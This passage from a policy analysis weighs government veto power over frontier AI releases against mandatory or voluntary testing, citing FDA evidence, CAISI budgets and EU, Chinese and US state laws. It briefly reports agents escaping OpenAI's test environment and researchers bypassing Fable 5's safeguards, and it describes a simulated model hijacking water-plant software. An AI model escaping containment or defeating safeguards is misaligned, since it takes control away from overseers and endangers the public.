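Castro contrasts CAISI, which at its best works through technical evaluation and shared learning, with the European Union's AI Act, which works through legal duties and penalties. In his words, "the U.S. government is poised to be a collaborator, the EU an adversary." A tester with a veto might lose the cooperation it now gets through goodwill, such as UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI's engineers. Developers cooperate with UK AISI because they find it useful, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can trigger enforcement against them.

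Events since Castro wrote in May have weakened his contrast between collaborators and agencies that can punish developers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5 in June. Being a collaborator doesn't guarantee access either. UK AISI can't punish anyone, yet Anthropic bypassed it, and the White House asked developers to keep new models from it. European officials were frustrated at being left out of some testing, according to Castro, but Britain's experience suggests there could have been reasons other than penalties. And Danish air traffic controllers reported far more to their regulator once the law limited how it could use their reports.

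The risk to cooperation therefore comes from the possibility that a government could use a developer's disclosures against the developer, by vetoing a release or imposing fines. Requiring developers only to submit models for testing poses much less of a risk, though engineers might still share fewer hunches with testers they were required to meet.

### Permission to earn revenue

Loesel's main worry is the power that officials would gain over a company's income. A developer earns nothing from a new model until it launches, so an official whose consent is required can ask for something in return. Suppose a launch would bring in $20 million a day. A 30-day hold would cost the developer $600 million, so it would rather accept a demand that cost $100 million than spend a month in court, even if it was sure to win. The official doesn't have to refuse approval to create this pressure, because the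 developer can't launch until the official consents.

Officials could also start making demands unrelated to safety. Loesel imagines them first asking a developer to show that its model won't help anyone build a cyberweapon, and later asking it to explain "why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". He writes that China's registration rules for AI turned into a licensing system in much this way. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial launches.

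People on the left share this concern. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to new models before an election while denying it to the Democrats.

But officials have leverage without a veto, and Castro concedes that they could impose conditions through government contracts. A statute could also make abuse harder. The Atlantic Council article recommends that officials publish their criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a released model. They would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

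These limits work well against an order to withdraw a model, because officials have to write the order down and defend it. They would give less protection to a developer still waiting for approval, unless the law also let it launch after a deadline. Political leverage is therefore a serious objection to a veto, especially one that officials can exercise by doing nothing, but a weak objection to compulsory testing if the developer may launch whatever the result.

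### Two lessons from the Fable 5 suspension

Opponents of mandatory approval think the Fable 5 suspension shows how officials would use a veto. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, compares the suspension to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why, and predicts that companies will slow their releases if such orders continue. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) argues that if advanced cyber capabilities justified the restrictions, officials should have been sending similar letters to Anthropic's rivals.

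Conner concludes from the same events that the government already has a veto and that Congress needs to limit it. He cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. He thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review and mandatory disclosure, but he doesn't call for requiring approval of every model.

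The suspension shows that officials may act on undisclosed evidence when no published standard restrains them, but it doesn't show how they would behave under a clear statute. It is also a weak argument for keeping testing voluntary, because American testing was voluntary at the time. Londoño infers that companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch and its model was still suspended.

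Frazier, Londoño and *Out of Control* all end by asking Congress for a statute with clear standards. They still disagree with Conner, largely about how much power that statute should grant.

### Are AI models a form of speech?

Castro also argues that AI models are information products, closer to publications than to medicines. American courts presume that it is unconstitutional to make people get official permission before they publish something, which is known as prior restraint. A government defending such a requirement generally has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In the article that Encode reprinted, Adam Thierer suggests that government oversight of model releases could violate the principle against prior restraint.

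It is unsettled whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers what AI models produce. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two reasons to think it does: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies select and arrange what users see. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions whether the amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and calls the case law "messy".

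Lower courts have given each side some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code, so the ruling may not help developers much. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death.

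A veto would be easier to defend in court if it covered only specific abilities, such as taking over a computer network, because officials would then be judging what a program can do instead of the ideas it expresses. A power to refuse any model that seemed "unsafe" would be much harder to defend. Even a narrow veto might still fail, since the government would struggle to describe a 1% risk of disaster as direct and immediate.

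Informal pressure can also restrict speech, and it is harder to challenge. After Fable 5 returned with stricter filters, SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models refuse to discuss, found that the model's responses changed on only a small fraction of its test prompts. SpeechMap objected more to Anthropic and the government negotiating in private, because users can't tell which limits the government wanted and have no published rule to challenge.

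Mandatory testing is not a prior restraint if the developer can release the model regardless of the result. But the law may also require the developer to report the results, and courts treat some reporting duties as compelled speech. FIRE, a free-speech organization, says that compelled disclosures about AI raise serious First Amendment concerns. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use to judge such duties.

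| Standard | Where it usually applies | What the government must show | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what a speaker must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law may survive |
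| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

Elon Musk's company xAI is testing these standards in a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, and warned that xAI might eventually win. The company has appealed.

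An earlier ruling by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, may matter more for AI safety testing. The court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that the reports forced businesses to give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. A law that made a developer declare its model a catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge than one that made it report test results, such as that four of 200 simulated attacks on a water plant succeeded. The speech objection is thus strongest against a veto, but it can also apply to a badly written reporting requirement.

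### Delay and foreign competition

Castro argues that American companies would have to wait for permission while foreign developers kept releasing models, some with weights that anyone could download. The harm depends on how long the wait is. If American developers were six months ahead and each release waited 30 days for a decision, customers would see a five-month lead. The loss wouldn't grow with each new model unless developers needed revenue or user feedback from one model before training the next, because they could otherwise train the next while officials examined the last.

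If the wait were longer than six months, foreign models would reach customers first. Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, but Hassabis's proposal for AI allows only 30 days. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, calls short delays to complete safety testing "a reasonable compromise".

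Castro also doubts that refusing to approve an American model would keep its abilities from criminals, who could get a similar model from abroad. He compares this to restricting encryption in mainstream American products, which would not stop determined criminals from finding it elsewhere. But Conner writes that three American developers have a clear lead, so holding back their most dangerous models could give hospitals and utilities several months to repair their systems.

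But defenders may need the restricted model to make those repairs. While Fable 5 was offline, more than 100 security executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SpeechMap, they argued that officials had been alarmed by ordinary defensive work, in which a model finds a flaw, writes a fix and tests it. Sexton recommends giving trusted defenders early access, which would address much of this complaint, but small organizations might not be chosen.

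The harm from delay is an argument against any rule that postpones a launch. That includes compulsory testing without a veto if the developer must wait for the tests to finish before releasing the model, but not a duty to submit the model if the developer can still launch on the planned date.

### Costs that favor large companies

Large companies can afford a review more easily than small ones. If preparing for a review costs $10 million, that is 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $50 million. Most of the cost comes from staff, documents and computing power, so developers would bear it under compulsory testing even if officials couldn't refuse the model. Giving officials a veto adds the risk of an indefinite delay, which is hardest on a young company with one product and little cash.

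Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing could concentrate power. Someone with the full version of a powerful model can do far more with it than someone using a restricted service. If licensing discouraged developers from publishing weights, very few people would have the full version. This concern applies to a veto over open weights but hardly at all to testing.

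Some critics think the largest developers want rules for this reason. Out of Control quotes David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The newsletter adds that the Fable 5 shutdown may have helped the company by setting a precedent for licensing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would answer much of the cost objection. Anthropic's framework similarly uses thresholds for revenue and research spending. The company with a $50 million budget would then pay nothing, but it also wouldn't have to submit a dangerous model for testing. That gap will matter more if small companies learn to build highly capable models cheaply.

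Voluntary testing can also favor large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its testing framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Publishing it would remove that advantage without changing who decides whether a model is released.

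### Cooperation under the threat of regulation

The Trump administration has said it will not require approval. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the administration's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on July 3 that "There will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out".

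Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent AI safety regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the body that oversees American stockbrokers does. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) says the plan was partly meant to satisfy technology companies that found the government's approach inconsistent.

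Congress now looks more likely than the White House to make testing compulsory. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced AI, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) points out that any such law would have to survive a presidential veto.

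The possibility of a law gives developers a reason to cooperate before it passes. Ball and Frazier made this part of their case for a short voluntary testing period, which they thought was the best way to keep a mandatory one "off the table". A company that cooperates for this reason is still legally acting voluntarily, and it can withdraw if it decides the law is unlikely or would be tolerable. It has less freedom when the threat is immediate, as it was for OpenAI during the Fable 5 suspension.

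Developers also have a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on any threat, because the institutes' findings help them improve their safeguards.

Cooperation under threat of legislation may be legally voluntary, but it is less likely to be candid. A company that wants to prevent a law needs officials to see it taking part in tests, but it doesn't need the tests to find anything, and an alarming result might persuade Congress to act.

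Suppose a mandatory law would cost a developer $1 billion. If the developer tells CAISI about the water-plant attack, the chance of such a law rises by two percentage points, an expected loss of $20 million. If it hides the attack and the public later finds out, the chance rises by 30 points, an expected loss of $300 million. Telling CAISI is then the better choice only if the developer thinks the chance of exposure is more than about 7% (20 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.07). The threat of a law can therefore discourage disclosure much as a veto can, but unlike a veto, it doesn't give the tester the power to insist on a repair.

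## Could an approving body judge models accurately and in time?

A veto over releases protects the public only if the approving body can tell dangerous models from safe ones before the models are out of date. American drug regulators have had about a century to learn to judge medicines. Carpenter and Ezell set out six conditions that make approval workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

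| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the law can define | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers keep modifying |
| Companies the regulator can identify | A sponsor submits each application | A few leading developers, plus many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, measured in large trials | Useful tests of some abilities, few agreed measures of catastrophic risk |
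| Testing the regulator can see | Registered trials that involve clinics and outside statisticians | Tests on the developer's own computers |
| Development the regulator can see | Insurers and doctors make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs are hard to hide, but later changes are easy to hide |
| An industry and professions that help enforce the rules | A manageable number of firms, with doctors controlling prescriptions | A young auditing industry and unsettled rules on liability |

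An approving body would find it easiest to identify the companies it needs to regulate. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for one agency to know well. Regulators could also detect most large training runs, because these need so much computing power that a data center's owner would notice. Cheaper training methods could make both tasks harder.

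Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles. One is the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development and release. The other, perhaps more important, is that AI lacks the well-defined risks and large samples that drug regulators rely on. Doctors know what drug-induced liver damage looks like, how to measure it and what usually happens to the patient, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

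Carpenter and Ezell don't regard these obstacles as permanent. A 1906 law let the American government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over most new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. AI regulation could likewise begin with reporting duties and advisory tests, from which officials could learn what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

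### No agreed meaning of "safe enough"

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms for patients with a particular disease. A frontier model's users are not limited in this way, and it may harm people who have never used it. An authority would therefore need a rule for how much risk to accept on other people's behalf.

A test result can't supply that rule. The imaginary model in the water-plant example took over the plant's software in 2% of runs. An attacker who could make 200 undetected attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98). If real plants locked intruders out after one failure, the risk to each plant would stay near 2%. If criminals could already get the same help from another model, refusing this one would prevent little harm. The same 2% could therefore justify approval or refusal, depending on facts that more runs of the test would not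 reveal.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that testers have no accepted method for measuring some dangers, such as loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law uses the term "severe risk" without defining it. The institute compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

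The classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 determines only which models the government asks to examine, so it doesn't fill this gap. A model can cross it and still be safe enough to release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold and applies it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. The paper suggests using federally funded research centers, such as one run by the nonprofit MITRE, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. That would improve the measurements, but officials would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

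Tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare simulated attacks on AI models to the stress tests regulators run on financial institutions. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An authority could apply its standard perfectly and still approve a model that is dangerous in a way nobody tested for.

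### Flaws that appear after release

Drug regulators miss many problems even with large trials. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 32% later had a safety event, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Most of the 123 events were not grounds for a ban. Three were withdrawals, and the rest were prominent new warnings on the label or public safety notices.

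The FDA's accelerated approval process relies on early signs of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way later had a safety action, a median of 2.2 years after approval. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 32% because it includes milder label changes.

AI flaws can surface much faster. Amazon's researchers, for example, got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch. An authority that could suspend a hosted model might therefore correct a mistaken approval within days. It could not do this for models with published weights, so its first decision on them would have to be more reliable.

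Some regulators approve a product on condition that the company keeps testing it. This works poorly if the company loses interest once it can sell the product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI developer would have even less interest in finishing a study of a model it had already replaced.

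### Updates and internal use

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or change its filters. Customers can make some of these changes too. Approval of the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested would have been a poor guide to the version that succeeded twice as often about a month later.

The law therefore has to specify which changes need a new review. If every change needed one, the authority would spend much of its time on trivial updates, and safety repairs would be delayed. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, and a compulsory 30-day review would have left users exposed for another month. If only models with new names needed approval, developers could call a major upgrade a minor one. It would be better to require a review when tests show a gain in a dangerous ability, and to exempt repairs, but developers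 would have to test each substantial update and report the results honestly.

A release rule also does not cover models that stay inside the company, including those behind the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, where it poses little danger. Thieves can copy an unreleased model, however, and its developer can use it.

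Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for a large training run or for operating the data center where it takes place. This would cover more of the danger, but officials would have to judge a model before anyone could test it. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, instead asks Congress to require openness about the risks of automated AI research, along with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Those duties would apply whether or not the developer released the model.

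### How much testing can CAISI afford?

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include part of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress puts the total at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years from a federal technology fund. Sexton uses the $15 million figure, while ABC News gives only the $10 million, about an eighth of what UK AISI receives.

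The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which is also Sexton's minimum. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a limited version of its current duties and $84 million for all of them.

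The table shows the most testing that each of these budgets could buy if CAISI spent it all on technical staff who did only testing. It assumes that the five leading developers each submit eight new models or major versions a year, or 40 reviews in total. The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000.

| Budget | Amount per year | Technical staff | Staff-years per model |
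|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 29 | 0.7 |
| Appropriation plus loan | $15 million | 43 | 1.1 |
| House committee bill | $20 million | 57 | 1.4 |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 77 | 1.9 |
| Institute for Progress, all duties | $84 million | 240 | 6.0 |
| Sexton's minimum | $100 million | 286 | 7.1 |

METR spent about half a staff-year on a single question, how fast Anthropic was improving its models. With $10 million, CAISI would have little more than half a staff-year per model to examine cyber, biological and chemical dangers and loss of control.

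The real figures would be lower, because CAISI also develops standards, studies foreign models and advises other agencies. The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan allots only $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. At $350,000 a person, that pays for about 39 people, or one staff-year per model. Some tests that the plan assumes will last for many years may also need major updates sooner. Models went from failing UK AISI's Cooling Tower simulation to completing it within about a month.

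These estimates are for an advisory body. An approving authority would also need lawyers, formal records and staff to handle appeals, so $84 million is probably too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Even the highest figure is small compared with the damage a dangerous model could do, so the expense is a weak reason to reject mandatory approval. But it would be a mistake to create the veto before securing the money.

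Money would not solve every staffing problem. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. For a comparison of staff size, Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

### Drug deadlines and later safety problems

An understaffed authority with a deadline may approve products it has not finished examining. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which in 1992 gained the right to collect large fees from drug companies and in return agreed to faster reviews. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

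Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote the AI paper with Ezell, studied the effects of the FDA's deadlines with two Harvard colleagues, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker. They compared how often safety problems later appeared in drugs approved shortly before a deadline and in drugs approved at other times. The Harvard News Office (2008) quotes Carpenter saying that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline".

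The FDA found errors in the study, and Carpenter corrected them a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and corrected results. A severe problem here means the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

| Approval date | Drugs | Severe problems, first version | Severe problems, corrected |
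|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before a deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| Any other time | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The difference is large but depends on few cases. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA's own records also omitted many.

The study can't show that haste caused the problems. A drug with worrying results takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause harm later. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalyzed a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues that had found a similar pattern. After correcting errors and accounting for other differences between drugs, the reanalysis found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist when he defended the agency's position in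 2008, but the criticism is specific enough for others to check.

Later research gives Carpenter some support. In Downing's study of 222 medicines, those approved near a deadline had 90% more safety events than others after adjustment for several differences, though the plausible range was wide, from 19% to 205% more. The abstract, which appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, also reports that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had 54% fewer events. This suggests that fast reviews are not always dangerous, although the easiest cases may have received the quickest reviews.

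Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied informal deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths, especially those that regulators rushed most. Difficult applications are less likely to explain this result, because a drug's risks have no obvious connection with the calendar. Together, the studies make it likely that pressure to finish by a particular date leads to some bad approvals, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

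### Would 14, 30, 45 or 90 days be enough?

The drug studies can't show which window is right for AI, because they compare decisions close to a deadline with other decisions, and the FDA's deadlines were several times longer than most of these windows. They do suggest that an authority will leave its hardest cases until the last few days, whatever the limit. A law should therefore specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear on the final day.

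The length of the window mostly determines whether testers can try again. The table assumes 40 reviews spread evenly over a year.

| Window | Weekdays | Reviews in progress at once | What testers could probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 1.5 | Run tests they had already prepared |
| 30 days | 21 | 3.3 | Run prepared tests and follow up a few surprises |
| 45 days | 32 | 4.9 | Design a new test, or check one repair |
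| 90 days | 64 | 9.9 | Go through several rounds of attack and repair |

The last column is an estimate based on what testers have reported. Fourteen days is a week less than the three weeks that Charnock and colleagues consider too short for original work, and 30 days is just enough for the European code's 20 business days. UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, so 90 days is closer to what that kind of work takes.

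A longer review window doesn't give the authority more staff time for each model, because more reviews overlap. With 29 testers and 40 models a year, each model gets about 0.7 staff-years whether the window is 14 days or 90. Without more staff, a longer window helps only where testers must wait for something, such as a repair or a long automated run.

A long review can also outlast the gap between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 90 days after GPT-6 Astra. If a 90-day review had started when GPT-6 Astra was ready to launch, its successor would have been ready before the authority had to decide. The authority might then approve a model that few customers still wanted. A 30-day window avoids most of that problem, provided testers get access to earlier versions during development and prepare their tests beforehand.

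### When would approval stop more dangerous models?

Suppose 40 models reach the authority in a year, two of them are dangerous, and the authority detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. On average, it would block 1.6 dangerous models, miss 0.4 and wrongly block 3.8 of the 38 safe ones. About seven in ten blocked models would therefore be safe, even though the authority's tests are fairly good, because dangerous models are rare.

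Advisory testers might detect more, since developers have less reason to hide bad results from someone who can't block a launch. If the testers detect 90% of dangerous models and developers act on 80% of the warnings, advisory testing stops 1.44 dangerous models (2 × 0.9 × 0.8). Approval does slightly better, but if developers respond to the veto by sharing less and the authority's detection rate falls to 60%, it stops only 1.2.

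The same rule lies behind the earlier comparison of 100 flawed models. Let n be the number of dangerous models, a the share that the approving authority detects, v the share that advisory testers detect, and h the share of warnings that developers heed. Approval stops n × a dangerous models and advisory testing stops n × v × h, so approval stops more only if:

a > v × h

In the example, the authority has to detect more than 72% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8). The rule doesn't depend on n, so people who disagree about how common dangerous models are can still use it. More money for testers would raise both a and v, so it doesn't automatically favor either system.

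The result depends on h, the share of warnings that developers heed. If they heeded 95%, the authority would need to detect more than 85.5% of dangerous models, and the authority in the example would do worse than advisory testing. If they heeded only half, the threshold would fall to 45%, and approval would do better than advisory testing even with detection at 60%. Nobody has published a figure for h, and the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe aren't enough to estimate it. Developers probably heed fewer warnings when the only remedy is to hold the model back. CAISI could better inform the debate by publishing how many serious warnings it gives and how many lead to a repair before launch.

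Whether approval is worthwhile also depends on how many safe models it blocks. If testers detect 80% of dangerous models, approval stops 0.16 more of them a year than advisory testing does but wrongly blocks 3.8 safe ones, or about 24 for each additional dangerous model stopped. If each wrongful refusal costs $600 million, the cost of a 30-day hold in the earlier example of official leverage, approval would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did more than about $14 billion in harm. This comparison is a little biased against approval because it leaves out advisory testers' false alarms. If they wrongly warned about 10% of safe models and developers heeded 80% of those warnings, the threshold would fall to about $3 billion.

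A missed deadline can also reverse the result. Suppose the law lets a model launch when time runs out, and the authority finishes only 85% of its reviews in time. It would then stop 68% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.85), which is below the 72% it needs. The figure could be even lower, because the hardest cases are the most likely to run late. Advisory testers with the same backlog would miss some models too. Congress could instead make every launch wait for a decision, but safe models would then be delayed whenever the authority was short of staff.

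## Which laws and bills require testing, and which let a government block release?

China is the only jurisdiction compared here whose laws, as of December 2026, require companies to get official clearance before opening a generative AI service to the public. The European Union's AI Act lets developers release a model without approval, but the European Commission can then restrict the model or have it withdrawn. California and New York require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but give officials no power to stop a release. The three newest proposals in the US Congress would all let the federal government block a model, and one would require approval before release.

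### The laws compared

| | EU: AI Act | China: generative AI measures | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
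| Who tests | The developer; officials may run their own evaluation | The company, then officials | The developer | The developer |
| When | Before launch and for as long as the model is on the market | Before public launch | No fixed date, but a report is due by launch | No outside test before launch |
| Who can block | The Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model | The internet regulator, by withholding registration | Nobody | Nobody |
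| What the developer must disclose | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents | Its security assessment and test results | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and incidents | A safety framework and incidents |
| How shared information is protected | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | Developers may redact what they publish; incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Developers may redact what they publish |
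| Status in December 2026 | In force; the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026 | In force since August 15, 2023 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted; developers must register by January 1, 2027 |

California and New York have transparency laws. The European law also requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, but it does not require government approval before release. China's law now does in practice.

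### Europe can withdraw a model but does not approve it

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so officials can know about a model well before launch. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

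Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send a report on each new model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office does not have to approve the report before launch.

The Commission's stronger powers apply after release. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the source code. If necessary, it can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for refusing access or giving incomplete or misleading answers. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, roughly what a 30-day hold cost in the earlier example.

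The developer of the imaginary water-plant model would therefore take a serious risk if officials asked for its cyber test results and it left out the four successful attacks. But the developer still designs most of its own tests, and officials have to know enough to ask for the results.

### How registration became approval in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and registration for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The registration procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file within ten working days after starting a service, but the Cyberspace Administration of China has made registration a condition of launch for generative AI. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after officials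 cleared it.

A company first tests its own model. A national standard requires it to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination or privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company submits its results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials can question the model themselves and ask for changes. The national regulator's public list of services that have completed the process had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

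Officials never have to formally refuse an application, because they can keep returning it until the company gives up or changes the model. Loesel fears that registration in the United States could drift into licensing in this way.

The Chinese system is a poor guide to whether approval would catch dangerous capabilities. It mainly tests what a chatbot will say, so a model that could take over a water plant might pass. Because the pass mark is published, companies can also train their models to meet it. The measures don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

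### What California and New York require developers to reveal

SB 53 requires every covered developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These companies must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. They also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover.

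A company could meet all these requirements and disclose little about the water plant attack. The law requires a summary rather than a list of test runs, and lets the company redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The company must describe what it redacted and keep the full version for five years. It would not have to report the attack as a safety incident either, because the attack happened in a simulation and hurt nobody.

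The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general. All five engineers who know about the attack would probably qualify. California may therefore be most likely to learn of a result like this before launch from a whistleblower.

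New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), a news digest, reported in November that the state had begun registering large developers. The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even with the ban, developers would not have needed the state's consent before launch. They would have judged the risk themselves and been held accountable for it afterward.

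Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

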